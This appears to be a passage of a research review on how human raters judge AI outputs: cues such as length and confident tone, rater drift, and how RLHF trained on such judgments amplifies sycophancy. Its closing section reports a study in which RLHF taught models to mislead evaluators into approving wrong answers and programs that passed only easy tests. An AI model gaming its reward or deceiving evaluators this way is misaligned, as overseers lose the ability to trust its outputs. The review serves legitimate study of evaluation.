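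The model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five unmentioned features instead raised it to 23.1%. Adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

This analysis doesn't measure whether an answer was correct, so it doesn't establish that people say they want facts and then reward length. The factuality score counts "1859" and "1869" equally because both are numbers. A rater who checked every date and rewarded only the right ones could therefore look like someone who didn't care about facts.

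Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link between people's priorities and their ratings. People may lack insight into what they reward. The text measures may not capture what people mean by words like "factual". People may reward different things in different conversations, so no single set of priorities describes what they reward. Where a link does appear, it may come from averaging many opinions or from a general sense of which models are good.

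The evidence suggests that poor measurement is at least part of the answer. People who rated a quality as more important gave hardly any extra weight to its stand-in (0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08), but they gave higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. In a statistical model that included both measures, the average effect was 0.85 points for other people's perceptions and zero for the stand-ins. The link with other people's perceptions was specific to the matching quality, since it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong one.

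The sliders did therefore measure something, but the other participants' perceptions may themselves have been impressions, since people also perceived longer answers as more factual. If everyone mistakes length for factuality, people who value factuality will favour the models that others call factual, and their priorities will match their ratings even if nobody has checked a fact. Averaging may also partly explain the stronger link, because an average over many raters is less noisy than a word count from one answer. Context had some effect too, with length worth 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics.

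After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite answer had done on each quality and how much that quality had influenced their choice. The two ratings were closely related (a standardised association of 0.55), but the influence ratings were barely related to the answers' measured features (0.013 for the feature standing in for that quality and 0.026 for length). Someone who found an answer factual usually reported choosing it because it was factual. That report may be sincere, but it doesn't explain why the answer seemed factual. Participants also gave both ratings at the same time and on similarly worded scales, which probably made the ratings agree more.

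People described what influenced their ratings more accurately when they commented on something concrete. Participants could comment freely on each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. The relative priorities participants set with sliders did not detectably improve predictions of how much weight they gave length. The researchers' method found only about a fifth of the requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

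The stockings result applies only partly to ratings of AI answers. Few people would guess that a stocking's position on a table affects their opinion of it, but raters can see that an answer is long and often know whether they like that. Some of the weight they give to length may therefore be a real preference. Length is an impression cue only when it raises a rating without making the answer better for the reader.

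### Assertive wording

A stronger test is to change a cue and compare what raters report with a careful check of the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or in an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

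| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers and the crowdworkers ranked the tones in opposite orders by number of errors. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive outputs, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they found a little over half of the errors in cautious outputs and about a tenth of those in assertive ones. These fractions are rough because the researchers checked only some of the outputs, and the researchers concede that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased.

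The instructions changed the outputs' content as well as their tone. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors. The crowdworkers may therefore have been reacting partly to content. A cleaner experiment would compare outputs that state the same facts in two tones.

The crowdworkers may also have done little checking. They earned 60 pence for each pair they checked for errors, and the median pay across the study was just over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent about three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two outputs and look for several kinds of error. They may simply have taken an assertive tone as a sign that a claim didn't need looking up.

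Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) worry in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that evaluators are mistaking fluent answers for correct ones, because people tend to believe text that is easy to process. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales based on people's perceptions to judge whether AI answers were factually correct and complete.

Seeming to know the subject apparently mattered more than being easy to read, so fluency does not explain the whole pattern. The researchers also had the models write in either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones, which is not a significant difference, even though simple language ought to be easier to believe.

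The same study contains clearer evidence that an overall impression can affect judgments about facts. Annotators who saw answers written for a different question rated them lower for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

Later experiments suggest that a more assertive tone doesn't always make an answer more believable. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people how strongly they believed various claims before and after reading an AI response. Moderately confident responses made people change sides more often than hesitant ones did, but highly confident responses had no reliable advantage over hesitant ones. Participants were revising their beliefs rather than rating answers, and the AI was always right on factual questions, so the study can't show whether an extremely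 confident tone hides mistakes.

Hedging can also make people less likely to accept correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI system's contributions to a shared task. When researchers added hedges to exactly the contributions that were wrong, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges instead followed the system's own uncertainty, some appeared in correct contributions, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. People seem to have responded to the hedge itself, with little ability to tell whether it was warranted.

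### Citations and reputation

A citation gives a rater little evidence unless they open the source and check whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between AI systems that search the web. Claims with irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of being chosen about as much as claims with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These results suggest that most users were not opening the links.

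In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that people judging answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations overall, but from more diverse sources. Whether a long list of references impresses raters seems to depend on who they are and what they are reading.

People can form an impression of a model from its reputation before they see any output. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. People who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close.

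People's opinion of the model changed according to whether it had met their expectations, but how well they did on the tasks did not predict the change. The link with expectations is not very surprising, since people would naturally think less of a model that disappointed them. The finding about task performance depends on a rather noisy measure. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, roughly as well as the human raters agreed with each other. Still, the grades were good enough to show that stronger models produced better work. These participants were also rating a model they had used for a whole session, whereas raters comparing anonymous answers don't know which model wrote each one unless they recognise its style.

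### What raters read

Raters can't weigh the details of an answer they haven't read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what 300 crowdworkers read by blurring all the text except the part under the mouse cursor. Each person judged ten pairs from the Anthropic dataset that Wu later used.

People rarely skipped the reading, uncovering less than a tenth of the words in only 1.9% of comparisons. But they tended to skip the end of a response, especially one they went on to reject. Many seem to have decided partway through, so a rater who is otherwise fairly careful may miss an error in the last paragraph.

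People reread something in 54% of comparisons, most often the response they ended up choosing. The researchers interpret this as a final check before submitting. It is a strange way to look for errors, since readers are most likely to find a flaw in their favourite if they want to. People who reread agreed with other annotators more often, while people who skimmed agreed about as often as people who read more. However, agreement is a poor measure of accuracy, because raters who are all misled by the same tidy opening paragraph will still agree.

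Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 crowdworkers, who chatted with models about topics they knew little about. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a response. Some read steadily to the end, some went back and forth, and some barely read it. The researchers also tried to predict which of two responses each person preferred. Predictions based only on the text were right about 55% of the time, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The choices may have depended on personal taste, or people may have had little preference.

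*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory eye-tracking study of 24 people, also found that people read preferred and rejected responses differently. Such differences don't show whether the way people read a response affected their preference or the other way round.

Raters also don't necessarily use the details they look at. In a study by de Langis and colleagues, one participant comparing suggestions for flavouring beef patties lingered over a remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, but still chose the response that contained it.

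### Telling the explanations apart

None of these studies shows a rater reading a detail, knowing it is wrong, and still rating the answer as accurate, which would be the clearest case of gist-based judgment. A rating that looks bad may have a more ordinary explanation. The rater may not have read the detail, or may not have known it was wrong. The rater may have had no real preference and picked an option because the form required one. Or the rating may have been reasonable and the researchers measured the wrong thing.

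An experiment with the canal answers could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would write two versions of the long answer that differ only in the year, 1859 or 1869, and give them to different groups of raters alongside the same short answer. A blurred display would record whether each rater read the year. The raters would then answer a direct question about when the canal opened, and later compare the same pair again.

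| Explanation | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Raters who never uncovered the year give both versions the same accuracy rating, while those who read it do not |
| Lack of knowledge | Raters read 1859 and, when asked, believe it is correct |
| No real preference | Raters often choose differently when they see the same pair again |
| Poor measurement | Ratings do depend on the year, although scores such as length or the number of figures are identical |
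| Gist-based judgment | Raters read the year and know the right one, but rate both versions as equally accurate |

The comparison between the two versions matters more than what raters can recall, because if raters form their judgment as they read and then forget the year, the group that saw 1859 will still give lower ratings. The direct question has to come after the rating, because asking it earlier would prompt raters to check the year.

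A rater who chooses the same answer when a comparison is repeated may just be getting the same impression twice. To test whether the impression drives the rating, researchers could add a hesitant version of the long answer with exactly the same facts. If raters judged it less accurate than the original, tone would be the only plausible cause.

By this standard, the assertiveness experiment is the best existing evidence that impressions affect judgments of accuracy, but it does not rule out lack of knowledge, because crowdworkers who had no time to look up a claim would have had little except tone to go on. The objection about measurement applies most to the PRISM results, and the objection about weak preferences applies most to the swap experiment. If inattention is the main problem, de Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of responses,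 but these would not help a rater who read the wrong year and believed it.

Raters may have more information than their overall scores reflect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, some annotators gave only an overall score, while others first went through a list of possible errors. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors. The list may have led them to consider problems they would otherwise have overlooked, but people who have just ticked "factually incorrect" may also feel obliged to give a lower score.

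## How do rating standards drift, and what holds them steady?

Suppose the canal rater scores the long answer with the wrong year 80 out of 100 in January and 60 in March. The rater may be inconsistent, and might have given it 60 on a different day in January. The rater may have become stricter overall, so most answers now score about 20 points lower. Or the rater may have started checking dates, in which case answers with wrong dates lose points and the short correct answer gains some.

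Rater drift is a change over time in the standard a rater applies to work of the same quality. Random inconsistency isn't drift, because the standard stays the same. A rater may become stricter, which is drift in severity, or start checking dates, which is drift in what the rater counts as good. A developer can't tell from a single pair of scores which of these happened.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, choices depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a rater who becomes equally strict about both will go on making the same choices. But the same shift could turn many approvals into rejections, and it would distort comparisons between hundred-point scores given in different months. Random inconsistency pulls choices towards 50–50, so the reward model learns smaller differences between answers. A change in what the rater counts as good can reverse choices.

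### A model with changing severity

Testing specialists often use the many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of a piece of work from the severity of the person scoring it. A simple version in which severity can change over time is:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − λ_t − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of an essay, λ_t is the rater's severity at time t, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step from a score of k − 1 to a score of k. P_k is the probability that the rater gives the essay a score of k. Fuller versions add a term for task difficulty.

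In an invented example, a rater scores an essay with a quality of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the four steps have difficulties of −3, −1, 1 and 3:

| Rater's severity | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 57% | 2.98 |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 56% | 21% | 2.00 |

The essay is the same throughout, but it loses about one point when the rater's severity rises from 0 to 2.

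This version gives the rater one severity for all essays at a given time, so it could easily miss a rater who starts checking dates. That rater becomes harsher on some essays and more lenient on others, and the average may hardly change. Analysts can look for this by estimating a separate severity for each criterion, such as accuracy or style.

Drift is harder to detect when all the raters drift together. If everyone becomes stricter by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if the raters had stayed the same and the essays had got worse. To tell which happened, someone has to rescore old essays or mix in essays that experts have already scored.

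### Essay marking and classroom observation

England's national tests offer fairly direct evidence, because an expert panel had agreed "true" marks for the essays that the marking agency used to check its markers. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report for the National Assessment Agency, followed markers of an English writing test through repeated checks. On the shorter of two writing tasks, new markers began an average of 0.9 of a mark too strict, and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, both groups had drifted towards the true marks, with new markers about half a mark more lenient than at the start and experienced markers about a quarter. Most other changes over time were not statistically significant.

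These markers knew that the agency was monitoring them and that they could lose their jobs for poor marking. The data also cover only the check essays, and drift may have been larger in ordinary marking.

Averages can hide changes in individual raters. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate overall, but that individual raters' accuracy varied significantly over time. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated each rater's severity in five periods and found that raters drifted towards the mean. The strictest and most lenient raters presumably became more alike, perhaps partly because supervisors passed on feedback about severity during scoring.

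In a 2015 analysis of two years of classroom observations, Jodi Casabianca and colleagues found large drift in the observers' first days of scoring, and the observers disagreed more with one another as the study went on. Mood may also affect ratings. In two studies with about 5,000 videotaped classroom interactions, raters in a more positive mood gave more favourable ratings, despite training, certification tests and routine calibration meetings.

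The practical effect of drift can still be small. *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) followed a testing programme over repeated administrations. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, scoring of short English answers became slightly stricter, and essay scoring became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. According to Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the cumulative effect on students was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But a student's score combines many answers, so individual raters' quirks can cancel out. Drift could matter more for an AI output that only one person rates.

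### Retests of AI feedback

Few studies have asked people to judge the same AI outputs twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote one answer with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance.

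Raters can repeat their own choices only 68% of the time without any drift in their standards. Suppose a rater has a fixed favourite in every pair but picks it only 80% of the time. Leaving out ties, the probability of making the same choice twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a constant score difference of about 1.4 between the two options gives that 80% rate.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. After about three months, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, another 37.5% had risen by one point, and 25% had fallen by one point. The average rose by only an eighth of a point, so this looks more like inconsistency than a shift in severity, although Lin and colleagues treat it as drift. The sample may also have been very small, since all three percentages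 are multiples of an eighth.

A much larger retest used moral choices instead of AI outputs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the order of the details and the patients' positions shuffled. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time. They changed them least when nearly everything favoured the same patient.

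Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to facts such as years on the waiting list or number of children. Three patterns emerged:

- Some people gradually relied on fewer facts. This could reflect fatigue, or a clearer idea of what mattered to them.
- Others kept roughly the same weights but still answered repeated questions differently, much as random inconsistency would predict.
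- A third group shifted their weights substantially, as if their view of what was important had changed.

Each model is based on only 60 choices, so someone who answers somewhat randomly will also appear to change weights. The researchers split participants at the median on both kinds of stability, so the group sizes don't show how common each pattern is.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version. In 44 cases, an annotator scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. This is not a typical difference, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. In the wider set of 683 near-identical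 pairs, 136 (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips many verdicts on harm. They counted an annotator as inconsistent if that person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. This measure did not use repeated items, so an annotator who rated a mild question about privacy 5 and a plan for stalking someone 95 could look inconsistent for making a sensible distinction.

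The 13-point shift in average ratings is the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In a simulation with panels of five annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the majority verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Some of the flips may therefore come from changing the panel at all, rather than from the annotators' consistency.

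### Criteria drift

Raters may also need to see outputs before they know what they want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine people who build products with language models used a tool that turned written criteria into automatic checks. They graded a model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also revised those criteria as they graded.

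Some participants added a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they had not expected. Others reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two of them at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict for the purpose, or they may just have got used to the model's mistakes.

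One participant twice reported giving an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, although they didn't believe it was bad. A consistency check would count those grades in the participant's favour. Raters can therefore appear highly consistent even after their standards have changed, at least when they remember or can look up their earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would have stabilized with more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. The study had few participants, and some graded only about ten outputs, so it can't settle the question.

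*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes the same pattern and asks whether people are refining their standards or just reacting to quirks of the outputs they saw. The same question applies to language models that wrote criteria after seeing outputs. Showing two groups different samples of outputs from the same system could help answer it. If both groups ended up with similar criteria, they would probably have learned something about the task, but if not, the samples would be the likely reason.

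### Is drift a sign of gist-based judgment?

Drift is compatible with gist-based judgment but is weak evidence for it. A rater who has only a general sense of a good answer has little to refer back to, so that sense could shift with each batch of outputs. The three evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study relied more on fluency and form in later rounds. But the tasks and the rating forms also changed between rounds, so the evaluators might have behaved the same way if they had started with the later tasks.

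Ratings can also change because raters learn. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots, and prompted them again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Across 71 follow-ups, when people changed their ratings of trust, they mostly lowered them, explaining that they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. The study was small and trust was one of six qualities rated, so the pattern is tentative (p = 0.045). Still, a developer who treated such changes as noise could discard the better-informed judgment. Practice can also improve judgment, for example by making people who check facts more accurate.

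Fuzzy-trace theory does not clearly predict that gist-based judgments will be less stable than detailed ones, because gist memories usually outlast verbatim ones and a simple impression may be easy to form again. In the kidney study, people who spread their weight over more facts gave less consistent answers, and people who took longer were also slightly less consistent. This suggests that considering more details can make judgments harder to repeat. It doesn't mean that the consistent people were judging by gist, since someone who looks only at the number of children is using a specific fact.

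### Anchor items

The most direct way to detect drift is to give raters some of the same outputs again. Repeating these anchor items shows whether a rater's judgments have changed. If experts have scored the items, it also shows whether the rater has moved towards or away from the experts. Neither check helps much if the experts and the raters share a mistake.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't simply remember their answers. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

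One suggested minimum for judging an individual's consistency is 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but this seems too few for choices between two answers. With 20 repeats, a rater who would agree with themselves 68% of the time in the long run could easily score from about 50% to 90%. Twenty repeats are enough to spot someone who clicks at random on easy items, but not to rank ordinary raters. Pooling the repeats from many raters would give a better estimate of whether the group has drifted.

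The choice of anchors can also create apparent drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which scoring is so unreliable that every essay has an equal chance of getting a 1 or a 2 each time it is scored. If an analyst selects 90 essays that received a 2 and 10 that received a 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 when raters rescore them, and the raters seem to have become stricter. If the analyst selects 20 essays with a 2 and 80 with a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same raters seem to have become more lenient. Raters of AI outputs would likewise seem to have become stricter if a developer rechecked mostly outputs they had liked.

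The remedy is to compare the new scores with the scores second raters gave during the original scoring. If essays that first received a 2 averaged 1.5 from second raters at the time, an average of 1.5 now does not indicate drift. The analyst makes this comparison separately for each original score and then combines the results. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this method detected drift well and rarely reported drift where there was none, whereas the usual comparison of averages was unreliable.

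### Training and accountability

Frame-of-reference training tries to give raters a common standard before they start. Trainers define each quality, show examples of poor, average and good performance, and have raters practise and compare their scores with those of experts. Two meta-analyses, by David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt in 1994 and by Sylvia Roch and colleagues in 2012, concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. Most of the research concerns ratings of job performance, often by students who watch videotapes soon after the training. It therefore says little about whether the standard lasts for months. (Structured recall, another method from personnel research, targets what raters remember and not the standard they apply.)

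Criteria drift creates an extra difficulty for rating AI outputs, because trainers can't show raters examples of mistakes that nobody has seen yet. They could add examples as raters discover new kinds of error, but developers would then have to regrade some earlier outputs to avoid mixing two standards in the dataset. Raters who pass a test at the end of training may still score poorly. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments* criticises the pass marks on certification tests for classroom observers as an inadequate standard for accurate and consistent scoring.

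Developers can also hold raters accountable for their ratings. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability*, had 247 undergraduates play a manager in two sessions over two weeks and rate the performance of four simulated subordinates in videotaped scenes. The researchers varied the proportion of scenes showing good and bad work for each subordinate, so they could measure how accurate the ratings were. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately than those who did not.

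Accountability also made raters easier to influence. In another condition, the researchers told students that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. Students who had to justify their ratings then gave more favourable ones than students who did not. Accountable raters seem to have tried harder to do what the experimenter wanted. This helped when the experimenter appeared to want accuracy, but a hint about the desired result shifted their ratings towards it.

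A developer could easily give such a hint by telling raters that they have been rejecting too many outputs. The raters may then become more lenient and, if they have to explain their decisions, write plausible reasons for the more lenient ratings. The choice-blindness experiment showed how readily people can justify a choice they never made, so the reasons alone might not reveal the shift. Anchor items scored by experts would be more likely to reveal it, provided that raters cannot tell which items they are.

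## What happens when models are trained on impressions?

Collecting more ratings mostly averages out raters' random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a shared preference for long or confident answers. With more ratings, the reward model just learns that preference more precisely. Adding one term to the Bradley–Terry formula shows the difference.

### Why more raters may not help

Suppose each answer has a quality, q, and a strength on some impression cue, c, such as polish. The chance that a rater prefers answer A is then:

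P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(q_A − q_B) + w(c_A − c_B)]))

Here w is the weight the rater gives the cue. When w is 0, only quality counts. Suppose A is one unit better in quality and B is one unit ahead on the cue, so the expression in square brackets equals 1 − w. A rater with w = 0.5 then picks the better answer about 62% of the time, while a rater with w = 1.5 picks it about 38% of the time.

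The table compares these raters with two who ignore the cue, one of whom reverses 20% of their choices at random. It gives the chance that the better answer wins, with a single rater and then by majority vote among independent raters of the same kind:

| Type of rater | One rater | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | 73% | 93% | over 99% |
| Ignores the cue, reverses 20% of choices | 64% | 81% | over 99% |
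| Weight of 0.5 | 62% | 78% | over 99% |
| Weight of 1.5 | 38% | 22% | under 1% |

A panel of nine raters with a weight of 1.5 chooses the worse answer about 78% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost always does. Larger panels more reliably choose the answer that a single rater would choose more often than not. Adding raters therefore corrects random reversals, because raters who make them still choose the better answer more often than not.

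Even a rater who gives polish a weight as small as 0.5 will usually pick the worse answer if it is much more polished and only slightly less accurate. In the canal case, suppose the short answer is one unit better and the long one is one unit more polished. If raters choose the long answer 73% of the time, they are giving polish a weight of 2.

The calculation assumes that all raters give polish the same weight. Raters differ, and if some dislike polish as much as others like it, its effect partly cancels out. The calculation also treats polish as worthless, although a clear layout can be a real improvement.

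With enough of these comparisons, a reward model will score each answer at roughly q + wc. Developers normally test the model on comparisons they held back from training, but the same raters made those choices, so a model that has learned their preference for polish will still do well.

### What random label errors do

Wu, whose swap experiment found that people seldom notice when someone replaces their choice, also measured how unreliable labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, and trained two reward models on the data, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion.

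The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily as the share of reversed labels rose. It halved at about 16% reversed labels in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Pairwise accuracy, or how often the preferred response gets the higher score, changed little. In the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% reversed labels and by 4.5 points at 30%.

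The formula explains most of this. Random reversals shrink the gap between two scores but don't change which is higher until half the labels are reversed, and accuracy depends only on which is higher. If raters split 73 to 27 on a pair, reversing about 24% of the labels would halve the gap, and that rate lies between Wu's two figures. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that offset each other. At 30% reversed labels, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained without reversals on about 20% of test pairs.

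These errors came on top of those already in the data. Wu puts the existing error rate at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. That estimate looks low, because if both groups made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would mean each was wrong about a quarter of the time.

Errors on close calls did the most damage. Wu reversed the preferences in either the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps or the 30% with the narrowest. Reversing the narrowest nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the widest. Wu attributes this to the outsized influence of close calls on what a reward model learns.

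Impression cues are likely to cause errors when two responses are close in quality, because even a weak cue can outweigh a small difference. However, Wu inferred closeness from score gaps and did not ask people how strongly they preferred one response. The evidence that weak preferences are easier to change comes from Wu's tests of language models acting as judges.

The corrupted reward models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, yet the model still tended to rank responses by length (a rank correlation of 0.39). Random errors may therefore make a model rely more on an impression cue, perhaps because length is easy to detect when the model can learn little else.

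### Selecting for a cue

A reward model affects users only when a developer uses it to choose outputs or train a language model. The simplest use is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Wu did this with 200 prompts and up to 64 answers to each, then scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection improved that score by 0.335 when the selecting reward model was trained on uncorrupted labels, but was no better than picking an answer at random when half the labels were reversed.

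Yet each corrupted reward model gave its own selections higher scores as N increased. This was bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores is normally above the highest of 8, even if the scores are random. A developer who watched only those scores would see what looked like steady progress.

The experiment did not include a full round of RLHF. The judge that Wu treated as the standard had also learned from ordinary human labels, including any preference for length in them. The judge could therefore measure the damage from reversed labels, but not from impressions that the original raters shared.

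A shared cue doesn't necessarily make the selected answers worse. If quality and polish vary independently among 64 answers, and the reward model gives polish 1.5 times the weight of quality, the selected answer will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality and nearly 2 above it in polish. A reward model that ignored polish would select an answer about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality. Selection lowers quality only if better answers tend to be clearly less polished (here, a correlation between quality and polish below about −0.67).

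Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this for RLHF. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. When training is light, the change in any behaviour is approximately:

change in behaviour ≈ β × Cov(behaviour, reward)

The covariance is over the model's answers before training, and β is how hard the developer optimises for reward. For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with the behaviour and answers without it, where p is how often the model showed the behaviour before training.

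With a reward gap of 1 in favour of agreement and a β of 0.2, a model that agrees with false beliefs half the time will do so about 5 percentage points more often after training. For a model that agrees 2% of the time, the increase will be less than half a point. Light training can therefore do little to increase a cue the model hardly ever produces. Heavier training is less predictable, because a few rare answers with very high rewards can dominate the result.

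The reward gap comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Raters can prefer agreement in most of these pairs and still produce a higher reward for correction, because the formula averages log-odds rather than wins, so a few answers that raters overwhelmingly reject can outweigh many mild preferences. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, its average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.09), and correction gets the higher reward.

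Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply by asking, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses received a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the majority, where corrections scored higher.

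### Evaluators misled by a trained model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports what seems to be the first controlled experiment in which RLHF led people to approve of a model's outputs more and to misjudge them more often.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run tests on it. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and never saw the same question twice.

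For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from judgments of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests themselves. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings, but people's judgments did:

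| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result there doesn't come from the trained model attempting different questions.

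The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In the reading task, they also more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. The confidence figures are rough, because the researchers had set the payments for programs to discourage "unsure" answers.

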